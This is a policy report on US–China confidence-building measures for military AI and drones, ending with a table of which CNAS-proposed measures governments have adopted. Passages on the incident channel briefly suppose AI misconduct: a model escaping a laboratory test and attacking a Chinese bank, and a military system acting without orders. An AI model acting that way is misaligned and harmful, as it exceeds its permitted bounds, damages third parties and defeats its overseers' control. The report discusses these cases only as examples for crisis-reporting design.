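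Horowitz now describes CBMs as "not a panacea". His 2026 article divides the adoption of a new military technology into three stages, in which people trust it too much, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He expects the danger to strategic stability to be greatest in the first stage. CBMs would therefore be most valuable then, but a military that overrates its own systems is unlikely to see the need for them. He sees a similar problem with pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, since the countries most tempted by automation, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, may be the least willing to sign.

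Shoker and colleagues observe that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine does not seem to have provoked more escalation than the use of remotely piloted drones, which is some evidence that autonomy matters less than Horowitz and Scharre feared. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so neither had to wonder whether an attack was intentional. The incidents agreement is meant for countries at peace, whose response to an attack could depend on whether they thought it was intentional.

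### The case for a ban instead

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. For people who believe a machine should never decide to kill a person, rules on how drones approach ships address the wrong problem. A drone could keep its distance, show the correct lights and hold its fire until attacked, and still kill people without a human deciding that it should. Rules written on the assumption that such weapons will be in service could also make them look legitimate and reduce pressure for a ban.

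Toner heard a similar objection the week the commission published its report. People from campaign groups and from Europe told her the report was "extremely pro-autonomous weapons". They were reacting to its defence of America's right to build such weapons, not to the CNAS survey, but the report's CBMs had evidently not reassured them. Horowitz suspected that they did not believe American officials who said the country was not then developing autonomous weapons.

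Shugart argues in his 2024 report for CNAS that a ban on autonomous weapons at sea or in the air is very unlikely. The American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile can already pick out its target with its own sensors, and probably meets some definitions of an autonomous weapon. Jamming also gives the United States and China a strong reason to want autonomy. Shugart expects less public resistance at sea because the targets are mostly ships and aircraft rather than individual people. He may be right about public opinion, but the moral objection remains because a warship can have several hundred people aboard.

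Shugart's forecast is also partly an assumption. He presumes that no agreement will ban or seriously restrict uncrewed systems before 2039, then looks for measures suited to those conditions. This is a reasonable way to plan, but it is not evidence that campaigners should give up.

Scharre and Lamberth provide better evidence, because they studied attempts at arms control from ancient times to the present. They found that success depends most on a weapon's military value. States gave up lasers designed to blind, for example, partly because they lost little by doing so. Success is also more likely when the rule is clear, when states can comply and see whether others do, and when few countries need to agree.

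Some of Scharre and Lamberth's findings favour the campaigners. Total bans on poison gas, exploding bullets, landmines and cluster munitions have mostly done better than rules that allowed a weapon only in some circumstances. Limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing, which were rules of this second kind, collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might have controlled submarines and military aircraft more successfully by banning them outright. Rules of conduct for drones have the same weakness, because they also permit the weapon under conditions.

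Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded despite their complicated rules because only two countries had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. An incidents agreement between the United States and China would have both advantages. Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has almost no effect on whether states keep it, so an incidents agreement would lose little by not being legally binding.

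The table below applies their conditions to the two approaches. The ratings are a judgement based on their criteria, not results from their study.

| Condition for success | General ban on autonomous weapons | US–China rules of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Low military cost | Poor, because jamming makes autonomy valuable | Good in peacetime, poor in war |
| A clear line | Poor, because autonomy is a matter of degree | Good for distances and lights, poor for self-defence |
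| Visible compliance | Poor, because the difference is in the software | Good for movement, poor for the use of force |
| Few countries needed | Poor, because many can build such weapons | Good |
| The same rule in all circumstances | Good | Poor |

A narrow ban would work better than a general one. Scharre and Lamberth think states may be able to prohibit particular uses of AI that seem especially harmful, as they did with particular kinds of bullet. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons that target individual people would require the American and Chinese navies to give up little, and the two countries could adopt it alongside rules for patrol drones.

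Vignard gave another reason the two approaches need not compete. In 2021 she thought slow UN talks might lead like-minded countries to negotiate a ban elsewhere, as others had done with landmines. The countries with the most advanced military AI would probably stay out, and she asked what measures would then apply to them. A ban that the United States and China had not joined would not cover encounters between their drones. CBMs could become an excuse for refusing a treaty, but they would still be needed if a treaty were agreed without the major powers.

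### Zhou Bo and the Cold War model

Zhou, the best-known Chinese supporter of an incidents-at-sea model, reached his view before Horowitz and Scharre published theirs. In *中美潜在爆发点在南海*, a *New York Times* article of February 2020 that Tsinghua University reprinted with a Chinese translation, he named the South China Sea as the most likely place for an accidental conflict. He praised the 1972 agreement and called existing US–China measures "rudimentary" by comparison. He wrote that more rules would be necessary, including for AI.

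Zhou also quantifies the effect of the 1972 agreement, citing Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College, who wrote in a 2012 paper that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. This is more precise than anything Lehman offered, but Zhou does not explain how Pedrozo counted incidents, and the fall came during détente.

Zhou was a serving senior colonel at the time. China Focus' *China and the US* (2020) pointed out that he would have needed permission from his superiors to publish, and took the article as an informal sign of what military leaders thought. He had retired by the end of that year, so his later writing is weaker evidence of official views.

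Zhou (2021), in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, called for a long list of CBMs and suggested that the two countries lead in setting norms for AI-enabled military systems. He argued, much as Kahn did later, that militaries will be less willing to give up AI once they have paid for it and come to rely on it. Unofficial talks had already begun in Beijing in October 2019. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, describe three day-long meetings on AI-enabled military systems.

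Zhou's later writing puts less faith in agreements. In *War in the Taiwan Strait?*, an article for the South China Morning Post, he says that the existing US–China agreements have not fully worked. He thinks the real lesson of the Cold War is that the superpowers were willing to talk because they were about equally strong. He recommends starting in new fields where the gap is already small, rather than waiting for China's military to catch up, and elsewhere he counts AI among those fields. Stokes and Remler, by contrast, regard the United States as clearly ahead in using military AI.

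Drew Thompson, who managed the Pentagon's relations with the Chinese military from 2011 to 2018, doubted that a Cold War-style agreement would help. In SCMP's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*, he said that the US and China are not in a cold war and that Chinese officials regularly denounce "cold war thinking". He also said that no agreement would prevent an incident if Chinese pilots flew unprofessionally. He thought it more practical for China to resume the talks it had suspended.

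### Safety or security

The deeper Chinese objection is that rules for safe encounters benefit the country whose forces operate off the other's coast. Zhou describes two decades of talks in which American officers asked how ships could pass at a safe distance and Chinese officers replied that the Americans would be safest if they stayed away.

Hu Bo, a maritime scholar at Peking University, makes the same point in CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023). He writes that a code of conduct would seem to Beijing like "giving seat belts to speeders", because it would help Washington manage the risks of operations that China wants it to stop. The analogy leaves out the danger to China's own crews, such as the pilot who died in the 2001 collision. Hu's point is stronger for drones, because sending one already puts no American at risk, and rules protecting drones would also make Washington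 less likely to lose them during surveillance.

The disagreement also makes it hard to write a rule on distance. Zhou (2020), in *The risk of China-US military conflict is worryingly high*, explains that the United States regards some Chinese-held islands as artificial and believes its warships may legally sail within 500 metres of them. China regards them as natural territory with a territorial sea that foreign warships need permission to enter. Naval officers can avoid a collision without resolving the dispute, but any distance an engineer programs into an autonomous patrol boat will favour one side's legal position.

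Hu suggests starting on the high seas, where neither country claims sovereignty, and says that several meetings of Chinese and American experts reached the same conclusion. He also wants communication channels between fleets and regional commands, because the existing hotlines mostly connect people at the top. Starting on the high seas would be a sensible trial for rules on drones, but it would at first do little about the most dangerous areas, the waters near China, where by Hu's count the two militaries encounter each other more than ten times a day.

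### Openness, verification and suspended talks

In *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2022), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reviews public sources on mainstream Chinese thinking and practice. Beijing has often been wary of intrusive checks. In the nuclear test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, for example, it objected to letting other countries' intelligence trigger inspections, because the United States could collect far more of it. In *View From Beijing* (2020), Zhao argues that Washington will probably have to offer CBMs before it can engage China effectively on nuclear arms control. Rules that each side can check by watching the other's drones fit this outlook better than software inspections would.

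China's arms control white paper of November 2025 supports the same conclusion. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, notes that it was the first to devote a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI, and expects Beijing to become more active in these areas. Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* agrees that China wants to shape the rules, but finds that the white paper emphasises risk reduction and avoids commitments on transparency. An agreement requiring China to describe its testing in detail would therefore probably be harder to reach than one on conduct.

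American law is also an obstacle. Since 2000, Congress has restricted exchanges with the PLA that might improve its ability to fight. Zhou (2020), in *China and US may be rivals, but cooperation is possible and desirable*, says the United States must lift these restrictions before the two militaries can begin to discuss AI, cyberwarfare and space. That probably overstates the problem, since the militaries already discuss safety at sea. But an exchange about testing autonomous weapons could come close to what Congress meant to prevent.

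Beijing's habit of cutting off military contact in protest may be the most serious obstacle. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on maritime safety. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the PLA refused a hotline call from the American defense secretary. Shugart believes that China treats such links as a reward for better American behaviour, not as a tool for when relations are bad. This view also influences the American debate over whether talks reward Beijing.

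Shoker and colleagues report two other explanations for the refused call. Some researchers thought the PLA saw openness as a disadvantage because it would make American operations seem normal. Another said that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for mistakes. Better procedures will not help much if the first explanation is correct, but what the officer answering the phone is required to say matters if the second is.

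Governments can revoke CBMs to protest against a rival's behaviour. Supporters consider this an advantage because it makes CBMs easier to accept, but it is a serious defect in a crisis channel. Governments can still keep such channels open in bad periods. Russia continued to share information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine, and, similarly, an American delegation went to Moscow for the naval review in 1980.

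### A narrower Chinese proposal

In June 2026, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposed a channel that might suit cautious officers better, in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*. The proposal draws on Cold War hotlines and agreements but would limit the channel to finding out whether a dangerous event involving AI was real, local or spreading. The two sides would exchange a short set of facts, including when the event happened, what it affected, how sure they were of the cause, whether someone might have faked the signals, and what they had done to contain it. They would not try to settle blame while the incident was still going on.

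Qi also supports codes of conduct and, perhaps later, a limited exchange of information about testing. These resemble the topics Stokes suggested to Congress in 2024, and the channel would do much of what Kahn wanted an incidents agreement to do. Qi puts much less emphasis on how drones should manoeuvre. This avoids the argument over American surveillance, but it would leave encounters between Chinese captains and American drones without agreed rules until something had gone wrong.

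Qi warns that recognising a common danger will not by itself stop two suspicious rivals from provoking each other. Wang's article from Hong Kong, *China's military AI advances likely to raise risk of US conflict*, illustrates the difficulty. It summarised CNAS's 2023 report by Stokes, Sullivan and Greene as a call both to stem Beijing's progress in military AI and to negotiate with Beijing. A Chinese officer who read that summary would have had some reason to wonder whether Americans asking about a faulty drone wanted to prevent a crisis or find a weakness.

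## What governments have agreed since 2023

No government has signed an incidents agreement for autonomous craft. Since 2023 governments have mostly issued statements of principle on testing, human control and responsible use. The United States and China moved closer to practical arrangements in September 2026, when they promised a channel for AI incidents and a memorandum on military crisis communication.

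### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. That November the State Department issued a revised text with the first group of endorsing countries. By 2026 sixty countries had endorsed it, according to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. China and Russia had not endorsed it by then.

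An endorsing government promises to carry out ten measures in its own armed forces. For example, it should review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train operators not to trust a system too much. It should define what each system is for and test it rigorously for that purpose for as long as it stays in service. It should also be able to detect unintended behaviour in a deployed system and switch it off.

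These promises overlap with the testing measures that Horowitz and Scharre listed in 2021, but they do not cover encounters. Under the declaration, a navy that lost control of a drone ship should be able to deactivate it, but governments did not promise that the navy would warn nearby ships or explain afterwards what went wrong.

The declaration is not legally binding and requires no inspections or reports. Outsiders can check whether a government has published a policy but cannot verify that its engineers ran the tests. Endorsing governments agree to make their commitment public and to keep talking to each other. They held their first full meeting near Washington in March 2024.

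In October 2023, China responded to the American declaration with an alternative, the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Lawfare. The initiative is mostly about civilian AI, but it includes a call for major powers to be prudent and responsible in developing AI for military use.

In his 2024 report for CNAS, Shugart argued that like-minded states can create "islands" of norm convergence that influence states outside the group. The sixty countries behind the declaration are a large group, but there is little sign so far that they have influenced China. China has since accepted general language about human control, but it could have done so without any pressure from the declaration.

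Horowitz was working at the Pentagon when the United States launched and revised the declaration, and he promoted it in public. His involvement is the clearest link between a CNAS author and an official text, but it does not show that the State Department took any of the ten measures from his survey.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the American wording that Lonergan quotes. China's official summary included the same point. The leaders did not sign a document, define "control", or agree on any way to check it.

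The 2024 statement is narrower than an earlier Western commitment. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that promise to attack-warning systems, which the 2024 statement does not cover. The first version of the Political Declaration asked other countries to make the same promise, but the November 2023 revision dropped the clause.

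In February 2025, three months after the Lima meeting, Stokes, Kahl and their co-authors recommended criteria for human involvement in every nuclear process. The two governments have not published any such criteria. The Lima statement is still firmer than much of what followed, because both sides put the same commitment in writing.

Other nuclear diplomacy has gone badly since then. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at Horowitz's university, notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. Perry World House still thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than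 on other AI or nuclear issues. It has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept.

That hope is reasonable for promises about launch decisions, since few leaders want to hand those to a machine. It is less reasonable for AI that helps find an opponent's missiles and submarines, because such a system offers a real military advantage.

### The summit in Spain and the UN talks

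The 2023 conference in The Hague was the first in a series on responsible military AI. The United States and China both endorsed its short call to action, which is separate from the American declaration. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action".

The third conference took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its text of 20 principles. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee such weapons where consistent with national security. The text is not binding, and the national security exception lets each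 government decide what to share.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their rivals remain free. That may explain some of the refusals, but it is less convincing for the United States, which already requires much of what the text recommends. Another possible reason is a general dislike of international rules. In November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety.

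The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reports that a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. Experts have two years to draft a text, so there is nothing yet to comply with or verify. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots and other supporters of a treaty see the decision as progress in the right forum. It does not settle how two drones should behave when they meet, and the finished text may not either, since the talks are about the weapons rather than encounters at sea.

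### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the American and Chinese accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by the phrase. Washington emphasised business deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship. Stokes, Sullivan and Greene had avoided the term "strategic stability" in 2023 for a similar reason.

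The governments also announced a dialogue on AI safety. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. As the next summit approached, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that details were still scant and that earlier efforts had turned into exchanges of grievances or broken down over unrelated issues. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to start an AI dialogue, which produced one official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024.

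Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each government notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

### The channel for AI incidents

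Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published their lists of results the next day, and both lists included the channel.

China's list of its agreements with the United States, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes two commitments on AI. The countries agree to set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange in November 2026, and "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Neither commitment is a treaty obligation.

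The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has the same two commitments but refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Taken literally, the American wording would cover very little and would exclude patrol drones, because superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people. But Lawder and Chiacu describe "super intelligence" as the administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the governments probably mean the same technology. The difference in wording could still give a government an excuse not to report something.

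The published commitment does not define an incident, name the office at each end of the new channel, set a deadline for reporting or describe what a report should contain. The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline was much more specific and even gave the route of the cable. Officials may work out similar details for the channel, but in September they had agreed only to create it.

There is also no way to check whether a government reports what it should. One country may never find out that an AI model escaped from a laboratory test in the other, whereas both crews know when their ships collide. A definition of which events require a report therefore matters more for the AI channel than for a naval agreement, because a government can only complain about a missing report if both sides know that one was required.

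### Whether the channel covers military encounters

The published texts neither include nor exclude military encounters. The best argument for including them is that Lonergan describes the American proposal as being about "national security incidents", and a collision between an autonomous American ship and a Chinese destroyer would clearly be one.

Most of the other evidence suggests that officials had civilian AI in mind. The proposal came out of a meeting between a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for economic policy. Asia Times (2026) expected the summit's AI agenda to be about the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property. CBS News's report on the agreement linked the words "AI-related incidents" to its coverage of unexpected behaviour by OpenAI's models. The Chinese list mentions military crisis communication separately, after the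 eight numbered results.

Expert advice on the dialogue is broadly similar. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, recommends starting with misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, especially in cyberattacks and biology. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism that would also define red lines for "autonomous military escalation". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* responds that this is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase.

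The channel is therefore probably for civilian AI and cyber incidents, with military encounters left to the armed forces. If an American company's model broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, the new channel would be the obvious place to report it. If a Chinese drone ship collided with an American destroyer, officers from the two navies would want to talk to each other, and they already have meetings for that. Other incidents might not fit this division as well.

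The third case is harder. If an AI system run by the American military attacked the wrong computer network in China, an example Stokes and Remler wanted the governments to discuss, the attack would be an AI incident, a military act and a cyberattack at once. Chinese officials would not know whether to use the AI channel or a military one, and the Americans might be slow to answer on either while they decided what to admit. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing that a message sent through either channel must reach both the civilian and military officials responsible.

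Even if the channel accepted reports of drone collisions, it would help only after something had gone wrong. This is closer to what Kahn emphasised in 2023 and what Qi proposed in June 2026 than to the agreement Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021, which was meant to give both sides rules to follow beforehand.

### The memorandum on military crises

The separate military talks began in November 2025, when the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Malaysia. They agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025).

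In September 2026 the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention, which they are to sign "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. The Chinese analyst Wang Zichen told the AP that the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable" than the two leaders' personal relationship.

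American and Chinese officers held the fourth meeting of their crisis communications working group in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), officials agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels. According to the Chinese defence ministry's account in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), the two sides discussed carrying out what the presidents had agreed and avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI or uncrewed craft.

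Negotiators hoped to finish the memorandum before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. But disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report that the Russian magazine Profile relayed on 15 November. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the memorandum.

A memorandum that never mentions AI could still help after a drone accident, because a commander could call on the same line to explain a software failure or a pilot's mistake. Its value would depend on whether officers answered. China has let calls go unanswered before, most recently after the 2023 balloon incident, so a new memorandum would have to at least require a reply to improve on that. Unlike Shugart's draft, the memorandum as the governments have described it would not change how crews or software should behave before an accident.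 The 2014 memorandum would still be the main set of rules, and its gap on uncrewed craft would remain.

### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Lawder and Chiacu, who reported the interview for Reuters, do not cite any published text of the agreement.

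China's account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not present this as something Trump agreed to, and it does not mention military decisions. Bessent's version is compatible with Xi's statement, since military AI is a kind of AI. But a Chinese official could also say that Xi stated a principle but made no specific promise about weapons.

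Both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons that they made in Lima in 2024. The only detailed account of the 2026 commitment on other weapons is an interview with the US Treasury secretary, who described it as one of the main achievements of his president's trip. The 2026 agreement may well be real, but it is difficult to hold Beijing to it when only Washington has reported its terms.

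Bessent's own descriptions also differ. He first referred to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply to a patrol drone deciding whether to fire at a boat. The other two might not, because a single shot would be unlikely to count as a major operation, even though it is the kind of event the CNAS proposals are about.

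"Involved" is vague as well. Suppose an officer approves a drone's patrol in the morning, and in the afternoon its software classifies a nearby ship as attacking and opens fire. A human was involved in sending the drone but not in the decision to shoot. A stricter rule would require a person to approve each use of force, but that would be hard to reconcile with the main military reason for autonomy, which is to keep fighting when an enemy jams the communications link. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

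Both sides would also find it hard to check compliance. According to Shugart, an outsider can hardly tell whether software or a remote pilot controls a craft. Records of who approved what would be better evidence, but the military that owns the craft would hold them and would have strong reasons not to show them to a rival.

The understanding moves in the direction Stokes and Remler recommended in May, from nuclear to conventional weapons. Outside experts have also worked on what such a promise might mean. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

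Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said the two countries' rivalry would not affect the military understanding. This supports the view of Stokes and his co-authors that Washington can constrain China and negotiate with it at the same time, but only weakly, because a general statement about human involvement requires Beijing to give up very little. A demand for test data or accident reports would be a harder test.

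The governments had also scheduled a session of the AI Dialogue for November. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks say whether it took place. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Lonergan's assessment

Erica Lonergan published her assessment of the September agreements on 6 November, before the Shenzhen meeting. She prefers to judge the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which she defines as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She argues that the dialogue and channel are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of power, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

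This is the right standard for the channel. It would be unfair to call the channel, or the hotline, a failure because it does not limit anyone's weapons. However, her definition is narrower than the one Horowitz and Scharre use, and it would exclude the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which bound both navies. A confidence-building measure can be a binding agreement with detailed rules. The 2026 steps are voluntary because the two governments were ready to promise so little.

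In Lonergan's view, both countries have reason to talk because they share a concern about AI's risks, above all in decisions about nuclear weapons. She cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. But the two countries also see AI as central to their rivalry and to future military power, so they have reason to reveal as little as possible.

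She also observes that China considers AI a matter of regime and party security as well as international security. This could affect the incident channel, because Chinese officials might regard an American model that helps people evade censorship as a security incident, while American officials would probably refuse to discuss it in those terms. An early argument over this could use up the goodwill needed to discuss a real accident. It would be safer to start with a short list of events that both sides already fear, such as an AI system attacking a power grid or a military system acting without orders.

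Lonergan thinks the Cold War can help somewhat in judging the prospects, but that the geopolitical situation and the nature of AI create new difficulties and opportunities. One difference is that in 1972 the dangerous equipment belonged to two navies, whose officers could negotiate about it themselves. Private companies build the most advanced AI models, so a government may hear about an incident late, or from the press. The Cold War comparison is closer for military drones, because a navy still owns the craft and is responsible for what it does.

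### The CNAS measures and what exists

The table shows how far governments have adopted the thirteen measures surveyed in CNAS (2021), and the main later proposals by CNAS authors, as of early December 2026. "Partly adopted" means some governments have accepted the measure, or the United States and China have accepted only a weaker or less specific version.

There is no public evidence that a CNAS text led to the 2024 nuclear statement, the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding. Similar content alone does not show that CNAS influenced governments, because several of the ideas are older than the CNAS texts and governments had their own reasons for adopting them. Apart from Horowitz's time at the Pentagon, the documented links are limited. He and Scharre advised the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended some similar measures in 2021.

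| CNAS measure | Proposed by | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms for military AI | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Partly adopted | Sixty countries endorse the Political Declaration, but not China or Russia |
| Code of conduct | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Partly adopted | The declaration serves as a loose code for its endorsers |
| Unofficial talks between experts | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Adopted | American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 |
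| Talks between militaries | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Partly adopted | Regular talks on maritime safety and crises, with no public mention of AI |
| Public commitment to strict testing | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Partly adopted | Included in the declaration and the text from Spain |
| Openness about testing procedures | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Partly adopted | The Pentagon publishes its review rules for autonomous weapons |
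| International testing standards | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Absent | No standard that the United States and China share |
| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Absent | The AI Dialogue is for exchanging views |
| International autonomous incidents agreement | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Absent | A planned channel for AI incidents, without rules for encounters |
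| Marking of autonomous systems | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Absent | No agreed signals for levels of autonomy |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Absent | No agreed areas |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Partly adopted | The Biden–Xi statement, which is non-binding and unverified |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021; Shugart, 2024 | Absent | No agreed ban |
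| General crisis arrangements with China | Stokes, Sullivan and Greene, 2023 | Partly adopted | A working group meets, and the militaries have promised a memorandum |
| Ranking of military AI uses by risk | Stokes, 2024 | Absent | No published ranking |
| Exchange of selected testing information with China | Stokes, 2024 | Absent | No announced exchange |
| American declaration that its drones follow existing encounter rules | Shugart, 2024 | Absent | No declaration covering the 2014 memorandum and CUES |
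| Amendment of US–China rules to cover uncrewed craft | Shugart, 2024 | Absent | Officers still review the 2014 rules, with no announced amendment |
| Rules on radio contact, jamming, loss of control and unarmed areas | Shugart, 2024 | Absent | No agreed rules for uncrewed craft |
| Criteria for human involvement in all nuclear processes | Stokes, Kahl and co-authors, 2025 | Absent | The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons |
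| Extension of AI talks to conventional weapons | Stokes and Remler, 2026 | Partly adopted | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, without a joint text |
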